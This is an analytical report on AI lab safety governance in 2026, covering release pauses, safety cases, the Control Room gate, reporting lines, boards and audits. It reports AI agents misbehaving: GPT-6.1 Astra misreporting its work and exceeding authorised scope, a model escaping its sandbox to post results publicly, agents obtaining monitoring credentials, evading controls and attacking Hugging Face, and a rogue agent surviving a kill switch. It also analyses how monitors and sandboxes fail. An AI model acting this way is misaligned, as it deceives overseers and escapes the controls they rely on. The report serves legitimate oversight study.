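During that pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Researchers had flagged the model's behaviour in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. It had improved in some ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but it sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article did not identify.

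With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI faced a trade-off similar to the one it had faced with GPT-4o, when a new version was better in some respects and worse in others. This time it shelved the release because of the bad results, even though it had to announce the decision a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her explanation but doesn't establish that she made the decision.

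The written framework applies to this case only indirectly. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent misreporting its work is far less serious. But a model that can break into well-protected systems also has to stay within its instructions, so OpenAI had reason to treat these failures as safety problems.

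OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its accounts of the summer pause and didn't name who ordered it. Outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended any of these decisions or whether the board committee had to intervene. The decisions show that the company was willing to stop expensive work, but not whether anyone could have stopped it if the chief executive had wanted to continue.

Anthropic's pauses are a little easier to trace, because its security team had the authority to put the April security effort ahead of research. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A team below the chief executive could therefore interrupt research, though someone above that team had presumably granted the authority and could withdraw it.

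### Safety cases before training continues

The Hugging Face attack showed that a gate before public release comes too late for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder example involving a model that only staff could use. They told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it got around its sandbox and posted them on a public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other researchers had already seen it and used its method in their own work. The results were harmless, but a leaked password or dangerous research would have been harder to take back.

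OpenAI's 2025 framework already applied to agents that substantially advanced the company's capabilities, even if only staff used them. At the High threshold for cyber capability, OpenAI also required protections against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. But a training run or an evaluation does not clearly count as deployment.

On 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed an earlier safety check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

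*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. The word "continuing" matters in OpenAI's version because a model changes during training, so a safety case that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the sixth. Someone therefore has to decide when the lab must review the case again.

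A simple case for one training run might make three claims: the sandbox will contain the model, a monitor will notice an escape, and staff will stop the run before it does harm. Suppose the sandbox fails in 1% of runs, the monitor notices 90% of escapes and staff stop 90% of those in time. If these chances are independent, the risk of harm is

1% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19%

If a model capable of escaping can also disable the monitor, the risk rises to 1%, more than five times as high. Agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for monitoring sensors in July, so the 1% figure may be closer to the truth. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer question the assumption that escape and monitor failure are independent, which she might miss if separate teams reported each percentage.

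A safety case covers only a stated use. A case for a sealed training environment would therefore not justify letting staff connect the same model to Slack, the company's code and the internet. To allow that, the lab would need to make another decision, with evidence about what the model does with that access.

By November 2026, OpenAI had built part of this gate into its software. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how its Control Room system works:

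1. A researcher links any job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case.
2. The job receives an identification number from Control Room.
3. Each time the job asks for output from the model, the software running the model checks whether that job may continue.
4. If a monitor has stopped the job, the software refuses the request.

If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, so the default is to stop. A researcher can't bypass the check just by ignoring an email. But neither Raj nor The Insider names the person who approves the safety cases. If the team that wants to run the job can approve its own case, the software will enforce that team's judgement without an independent check.

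OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts also makes stopping the default. Those alerts go to its safety, security and research teams at the same time. OpenAI didn't explain in its August account what happens if the research team is convinced and the security team isn't. Letting any one of the three teams order a pause would resolve such disagreements, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

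### Defenders, rivals and the cost of waiting

Critics of release gates can point out that delay also does harm. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal attack them. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that such models should help defenders before attackers find the same weaknesses. Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work after a release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections might flag such work by mistake.

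A release decision can allow some uses of a model and hold back others. OpenAI released Astra widely but initially limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to expand access for defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other defenders had to wait, and they may include small organisations with the weakest security. Limiting access would also have been a poor solution for GPT-6.1 Astra, because even a trustworthy user can't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work.

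Whether a lab should delay a release depends on whose losses it counts. Suppose a week's delay costs the lab $20 million, while a serious incident would cause $2 billion in damage, of which the lab would pay $200 million. If the lab counts only its own losses, it should wait when the extra week has at least a 10% chance of preventing the incident. If it counts everyone's losses, a 1% chance is enough. If the delay also exposed defenders to $40 million in damage from attacks that an earlier release would have helped them prevent, the required chance would rise to 3%. The benefit to defenders can therefore justify a faster release, but in this example a lab that counted only its own losses would still accept too much risk.

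Competition makes waiting harder to defend inside a company. If a careful lab pauses, customers may move to a less careful one that does not, and the danger may remain. To address this, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

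These conditions prevent OpenAI from citing a rumour about a rival, but they let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If several labs had the same exception, they could all become less strict than before while each stayed slightly stricter than the worst one. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the exception applied. Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust, which is a stronger check because the people who want to launch can't invoke marginal risk on their own.

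Later in 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman acknowledged that the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. In an essay summarised in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they called for common standards so that careful developers would not fall behind. Every developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might help labs agree on when a model needs closer inspection, but it would not have revealed the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

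## Whether safety staff should report to research leaders

Release gates and safety cases depend on people who are willing to report bad news, and that willingness may depend on who manages them. Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety staff have reported to a research executive. The company argues that this gives the staff more influence over its models. Critics reply that people who judge a model should not depend on its builders for their goals and careers.

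### Close to the model or free to judge it

Suppose a training team wants to add a reward signal based on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A safety researcher who attends the team's meetings can object immediately. If she works in another division, she may not learn of the signal until weeks later, from the finished model, when removing it would require more training and might delay the launch. She also needs the team's data and tools to test an alternative, and a research manager can order the team to share them. Conway's law holds that the systems an organization builds mirror its communication structure, which implies that a separate safety department is more likely to build filters around a finished model.

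The argument for separation is that safety staff may soften their objections if research leaders control their careers. If a manager has promised a model for October, a safety employee's objection threatens his goals, and he decides her performance rating and her next job. Even if he never threatens her, she may write "needs further study" when she would otherwise have written "unsafe". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that she will favour the work her manager rewards.

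A separate reporting line also affects what the chief executive hears. If research and safety have different bosses who disagree, the bosses have to take the disagreement to the chief executive. A shared boss can settle it alone, and the chief executive may hear only the conclusion. Research and safety share a boss at some level in every company, so the debate over reporting lines is about how high that level should be.

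Part of the disagreement comes from the word "safety", which covers both making a model behave well and judging whether it behaves well enough. Working closely with the people who train the model helps with the first job but can harm the second. Johannes Heidecke was responsible for both as OpenAI's head of safety systems. His work covered alignment, reward systems and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

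### OpenAI's safety teams before the merger

OpenAI has repeatedly created safety teams and then moved their staff elsewhere.

| Team | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after its two leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader left |
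| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven staff |
| Preparedness | Assessing severe risks from models and planning protections | OpenAI divided responsibility by subject in July 2026, but denies disbanding it |

Explaining his resignation, Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's main priorities for some time. Lawfare quoted his complaint that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute, despite OpenAI's 20% pledge.

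Leike did not give the reporting line as one of his reasons. His team had its own name, leaders and regular compute budget, but research executives decided whether it got the extra chips that mattered most to its experiments. When the team closed, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. The company was already arguing for joining safety and research two years before the 2026 merger.

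Lawfare said the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes beyond the evidence, because the company kept other safety teams, including Preparedness. But it did lose many of its safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and only about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. His is only one person's count, and it depends on whose work he included.

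Miles Brundage, the head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he had run into problems over research he wanted to publish. OpenAI moved the team's economic researchers under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not specify where the others would go. A lab may be able to move economists without losing much, but it is less clear whether anyone took over the job of telling executives that the company was not ready for AGI.

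Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that Achiam became "chief futurist" when the team closed. He resigned in July 2026. Gizmodo suggested that the team had succeeded Superalignment, but the team's stated job was to promote the company's mission, which is different from running experiments on how to control AI. Counting disbanded "safety teams" can therefore be misleading. Preparedness was the only one of the four whose main job was to judge the company's own models.

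Altman gave a personal explanation for the departures in a New Yorker profile, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. Reporting directly to the chief executive may not protect safety researchers if he disagrees with them about what matters.

### The merger of July 2026

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, becoming interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Zeff, who reported the changes for Wired, wrote that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving.

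Chen's main reason was that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them sooner, which he wrote had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, he added that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Having safety staff report to research leaders is a reasonable response to the late discovery of problems. A safety team with six months to examine a model can work from another department and request what it needs, but if it has only two weeks, waiting several days for access could use up much of its time. Faster releases also strengthen the case for independence, because people who set a rapid schedule have more to lose from an objection. Chen's memo explains why safety staff should take part earlier, but OpenAI could have arranged that without changing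 their managers.

Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary critical of the change. Safety systems had reported directly to Altman in May 2025, so the merger put two research executives between the head of safety systems and the chief executive. Stan counted the merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. If so, safety had moved out of research between the two changes. Frequent moves make it hard for staff to know whom to approach and for outsiders to judge any one structure.

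OpenAI's record does not clearly favour either arrangement. It shortened its safety tests and released the flattering GPT-4o update in the spring of 2025, around the time safety systems reported to Altman. Before the merger, staff missed the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack in May and June 2026. After the merger, OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, decisions that Glaese and Jain publicly defended.

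A leader with authority over both research and safety may have made the pauses easier to carry out, because she could tell researchers to wait. But OpenAI made these decisions after a very public failure, while investigators and rivals were watching. A better test would be whether safety staff could stop a launch when delay was expensive and nobody outside the company knew there was a problem.

Several other safety leaders left that summer. According to Axios, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and the Financial Times reported in August that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. These departures could reflect objections to the merger, but OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and other business executives, so some of the turnover probably had nothing to do with safety.

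### What happened to the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI gave the same denial to ETV Bharat, which reported it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

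Both sides agree that separate people lead the main risk areas, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI listed the areas as cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and said that all of their leaders report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and OpenAI's statement did not name a head of Preparedness.

Dylan Scandinaro had held that post since joining from Anthropic in February. According to the Italian news report *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (Adnkronos), he stayed at OpenAI and would now concentrate on AI that can improve itself. If so, the person who had led work on all the severe risks now works on one of the three areas OpenAI listed.

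Dividing the work this way lets a biologist lead the tests for biological risk, and everyone knows whom to ask about them. It works less well for dangers that involve several areas. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined hacking skill with cooperation and evasion of controls, and OpenAI said that such behaviour did not fit its usual categories. A cyber specialist might judge the hacking manageable if staff can monitor the agents, without knowing how well the agents evade controls. An alignment specialist might judge the evasion manageable if the agents can do little damage, without knowing how well they can hack.

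Constantin argued that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. Jain could still assemble one, since all three areas report to her, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. The team's name matters little if somebody with enough time and authority does this work. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing who compares the risks across areas, what budget that person has and who writes the combined recommendation for a release.

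### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also placed technical safety work inside research. When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, TechCrunch, citing an unnamed source, wrote that he would report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. His move to another lab where his manager would be a research leader suggests that the reporting line was not his main objection to OpenAI.

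That October, Anthropic also made Kaplan, one of its most senior scientists, its Responsible Scaling Officer, so he oversaw the framework that could delay its models. He knew the models well and had the standing to make researchers listen, but he also had to judge work he was partly responsible for. The framework's separate approvals by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust reduce this problem in the cases they cover.

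In 2024, Google DeepMind brought much of its technical safety work together under Anca Dragan, a researcher who led AI safety and alignment. Her organisation included people working on long-term dangers and people training the current Gemini models to behave safely. Internal councils reviewed risks separately. The chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, helped lead the Responsibility and Safety Council, so someone whose main job was not research had a formal part in the review.

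All three labs treat alignment as research, and they differ more in who reviews the results of that research. These arrangements may have changed since 2024, and none of the labs has published enough about pay, promotion and overruled objections for outsiders to compare how well the arrangements work.

### Risk officers in the 2008 financial crisis

Banks provide some of the best statistical evidence because many of them faced the same crisis with different structures. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk management. The index included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and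 active the board's risk committee was.

They measured extreme risk as a company's average share-price return on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Companies with stronger risk management before the crisis had smaller extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better operating results during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower extreme risk in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as director independence, mostly did not predict better results.

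Neither study could randomly assign structures to banks. A cautious bank may give its risk officer more power and also make fewer bad loans, in which case copying its organisation chart would not make a reckless bank safe. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, but a company can become more cautious and strengthen its risk office in the same year.

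The results are most useful to labs as evidence about rank, since an officer with high pay and access to the board is harder to ignore. They are less useful for deciding where to put alignment researchers, because a bank's risk officer sets limits on loans and trades but doesn't help make them. Banks also have decades of data on losses, while a lab may be assessing a danger that has never occurred. A bank's shareholders suffer when its loans go bad, but much of the harm from a model could fall on outsiders. If it did, good share returns would be poor evidence that a lab's structure had worked.

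### Spacecraft, aircraft and medicines

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven crew members, after a piece of foam struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the possible damage, but managers did not obtain them. Safety staff attended the managers' meetings but said little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff were independent in theory but depended for money on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

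The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would be responsible for the technical standards, decide alone when to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Its separate funding and decision-making powers went well beyond a change in reporting lines.

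This resembles OpenAI's experience with Superalignment, which had its own leaders but could not get enough chips. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly also matters at labs, since OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue in June 2026 after identifying the message board. An accident inquiry is weaker evidence than a comparison of many organisations, though, because investigators already know which warnings mattered. Labs also have far fewer written engineering standards to enforce than NASA had.

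Safety staff inside a company can feel pressured even when their authority comes from outside it. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House of Representatives committee investigated how the aircraft had won approval. Its 2020 report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees with this authority perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

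Boeing later changed who managed these employees. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the aviation regulator found that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. The survey measured what people felt, and doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes. Still, AI labs have less protection in this respect than Boeing had, because their internal reviewers generally don't act on behalf of a regulator that can take back the authority to decide.

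US drug manufacturers work under a stricter division. Federal rules require each one to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records and can insist on an investigation of errors. Production managers can't lawfully release a batch that the unit has rejected. The rule separates the unit's staff from production, but they still work for the manufacturer.

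A lab could copy the quality unit's power to reject and its right to see the production records, but the test would be harder to copy. A drug batch has to match a specification that the manufacturer wrote in advance, and thousands of similar batches may have come before it, whereas a new model has abilities that nobody specified. Even with the rule in place, inspectors often find manufacturers whose staff do not follow the quality unit's procedures.

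### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and argued in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic that the company's culture was "broken". He had led its work on safety transparency and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He therefore knew what the company told the public about its tests, though his job was not to run all of them.

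Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, learning from what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. In an interview broadcast by WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but was unsuitable for agents that act in the world. In his essay, he argued that the approach "guarantees periodic failures". According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent.

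Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", in a passage quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, but he thought the company went from one launch to the next too quickly to take the necessary care. He wanted labs to hire safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and to have enough redundancy that one tired person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

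In the published accounts, Robinson did not ask OpenAI to move its safety staff out of research. A separate department working to the same launch schedule could make many of the mistakes he described. But his demand for redundancy is relevant to reporting lines, because two checks protect a lab much less if the same pressure can make both fail.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a fault 1% of the time. Now suppose they share a manager who, in 5% of cases, rushes the review so badly that neither finds anything. The chance that both miss a fault is then

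0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 6%

Adding a third reviewer under the same manager would barely help, because the chance could not fall below 5%. Moving one reviewer to another manager would help more, unless the same chief executive set both managers' deadlines.

OpenAI stopped expensive work and withheld a model in August and September, before Robinson's essay appeared, which complicates his criticism. He might reply that these were further examples of learning after a failure. He had seen many launches from the inside, and his complaint about speed agrees with Chen's own description of shorter release cycles.

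### Embedded staff with another manager

A lab can have a safety researcher attend the training team's meetings but report to someone outside research. To see why this might help, suppose she can stop a faulty model only if she notices the fault and presses her objection until somebody acts. The percentages below are invented.

| Arrangement | Notices the fault | Presses the objection | Fault stopped |
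|---|---|---|---|
| Works in research, research manager | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Works elsewhere, separate manager | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Works in research, separate manager | 75% | 75% | 56% |

The combined arrangement does better here because neither column has a very low figure for it. It fails if the trainers stop talking freely to her. If she notices fewer than about 53% of faults, she is less useful than either of the others.

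At NASA, engineers and safety officers with "technical authority" work alongside a project, but their authority and funding come from outside its management. If they disagree with the project manager, they can take the matter up their own chain of command, as far as the agency's administrator. A lab with a similar arrangement would need a rule for what happens to a training run during a dispute, because the run could finish before the managers reached a decision.

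Two managers can also give a researcher conflicting instructions. The research manager could set her daily technical tasks, while the outside manager decides which risks she must examine and whether her work is finished. If the research manager can fill her week with other tasks, the outside manager will have little influence, so the lab also has to reserve time for the safety work.

A safety reviewer who stays with one team may gradually come to share its hopes for its model. Rotating reviewers between teams brings in someone who finds the team's habits strange, but it also wastes knowledge. If a reviewer needs six months to understand a team's systems, she is fully useful for half of a one-year posting and three-quarters of a two-year one. A lab could use longer postings and replace only some of the reviewers at a time. It should also be careful about where reviewers go next, because one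 who hopes to join the training team has a reason not to annoy it.

Boeing's experience suggests that a lab should make safety reviewers' pay and promotion, as well as their formal reporting line, independent of research leaders. Research leaders could comment on whether a reviewer understood the system and worked competently, but someone outside research would decide her rating, her raise and whether she is laid off. She also needs a path to senior posts outside research, or her career will still depend on the people she might have to overrule.

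Safety reviewers who own company shares have a financial interest in the company's success, whoever manages them. A reviewer with $5 million in shares loses $50,000 if her objection lowers the company's value by 1%. This matters more at a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was in 2026. A lab could pay its reviewers more in cash and less in shares, although they might then earn far less than their colleagues if the company did well.

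Not everyone who works on safety needs these protections. OpenAI could keep Glaese in charge of the people who train models to behave well, so that they can influence the next model, and have the people who judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold report to an executive outside research. Jain now leads both kinds of work, so this would split her department. The two groups would need shared logs and regular meetings, or the reviewers would lose the early knowledge that Chen wanted the merger to give them.

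## Boards, auditors, outside assessors and staff who raise concerns

If OpenAI moved its risk reviewers out of research, they would still work for the chief executive, who sets their budget and can overrule their manager. When he wants a risky launch, nobody below him is well placed to stop it, so a lab needs some checks outside the chief executive's chain of command.

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Outside assessors work for other organisations. Employees answer to the chief executive, but the law protects some of them if they report a danger to the authorities.

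| Who checks | What they usually see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Records, systems and staff across the company | Tell the board whether controls work |
| Board and its committees | What managers and auditors report to them | Delay a launch or replace the chief executive |
| Outside assessors | Whatever their contract allows | Publish findings, within the contract |
| Employees | Their own work, in detail | Object internally or go to a regulator |

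Board members have the most power over the chief executive but usually know the least about the models. A director may read a summary every few months, while an engineer who watches a model every day can spot a problem but can't stop the launch. The board can therefore do little with its power unless someone other than the chief executive brings it information.

### Internal audit

Banks and listed companies routinely employ internal auditors to test whether their controls work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, considered how a lab might do the same. They found little evidence that existing checks on labs cover governance, company-wide controls or compliance with the labs' own safety frameworks. Most of these checks concern one model's abilities or a security certificate.

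Under their proposal, a chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and writes a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The plan can include audits at three levels. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, after which on-call staff let a hacking evaluation continue, would raise different questions at each:

- **Model:** did the company's tests give an accurate picture of how well the model could hack?
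- **System:** did monitoring cover the evaluation, and did alerts lead to action?
- **Governance:** who could stop the run, and did the responders know?

Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to be the cheapest and to stay valid longest, because companies seldom change who decides what. That may be too optimistic for a lab such as OpenAI, which has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. A company can also pass a governance audit while its technical controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, but it had not patched the known flaw that attackers used.

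A lab could employ its own auditors, hire a firm or combine the two. Its own auditors would know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders might not trust their conclusions. An engineer who moved into audit might also have to review controls she had built, unless the lab imposed a waiting period. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to very sensitive material and may go easy on a client it hopes to sell consulting services to. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also note that a company can change its approach, as the British bank Monzo did when it went from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely internal one between 2018 and 2024.

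Companies commonly audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They suggest yearly audits of governance, more frequent ones for fast-changing risks and automated checks on technical systems. After an unexpected problem, auditors could do a rapid review in six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review would have been too slow in the summer of 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after the June alert. Auditors are better suited to finding weaknesses, such as a monitoring tool that does not cover evaluations, before an emergency.

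Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a sensible rule exists. They need incident records and interviews to find out whether people follow it, and logs or access to the system to test a technical control. That access creates a risk, because a thief who obtained a model's parameters could run the model without safeguards. A lab can reduce the risk with secure rooms, time limits and recorded sessions. If it still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than they would normally give.

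The paper adapts standards from finance and other industries but does not test them at a lab. Its main legal support is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code are expected to assign responsibility for giving the board assurance about severe risks, but each company can decide whether its internal auditors should do this. Auditors can't stop a release themselves, so their findings matter only if the board acts on them.

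### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay launches, stayed with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair at the time, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend the company board's meetings as an observer. Most of the foundation's other directors served on both boards, so they also had to consider the business.

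Not For Private Gain calls the July incident the most significant test of this arrangement so far. Even the leaders handling that month's server failure didn't know about the agents' message board, so the committee probably didn't either, and it could not have stopped an evaluation that it didn't know was dangerous.

Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom than most to put safety ahead of profit because the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. The company's main addition to that form is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust has five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company tries to insulate them from any financial interest in its success.

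According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares. It used this power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. On most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes through one special share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority decides, four founders could outvote all other shareholders combined.

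The trust does not fully control a majority of Anthropic's board. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the founders and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

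NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If he insisted on releasing a dangerous model, they could replace their three directors, but they would need a fourth vote to remove him, either from the seventh director or from someone the founders had helped elect. The model might already be in use by the time they had a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for directors or managers and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

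Because the trust has so much power over the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he knows an industry where companies must prove that a product is safe before they sell it. He also runs a large company. Two people could hardly examine a model by themselves, so the committee would benefit from auditors who report directly to it.

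### What happened when OpenAI's board acted

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and said it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no legal duty to increase profits, and nobody disputed their authority to dismiss him. He returned five days later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

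Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board when he returned. In May 2024, she told *The TED AI Show*, a podcast, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors therefore could not judge how well those processes worked. In her account, staff came to believe that they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction.

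OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not cause Altman's dismissal. That doesn't contradict Toner's complaint that directors could not trust what Altman told them. The episode is evidence of a breakdown of trust, but nobody knows whether the same board could have held back one dangerous model.

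OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and its main investor. Delaying a release is a smaller step that employees are less likely to resist, so a board may find it easier to do. If the directors had received regular reports from an internal auditor, they might also have been able to show employees evidence for their concerns.

In 2023, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's structure specifies more clearly than OpenAI's who may choose its directors, but its staff could still threaten to resign, and it depends on Google and Amazon for much of its compute. If Anthropic's trust ever helped remove Dario Amodei against the wishes of his co-founders and employees, it could face the same pressure that OpenAI's board faced.

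### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

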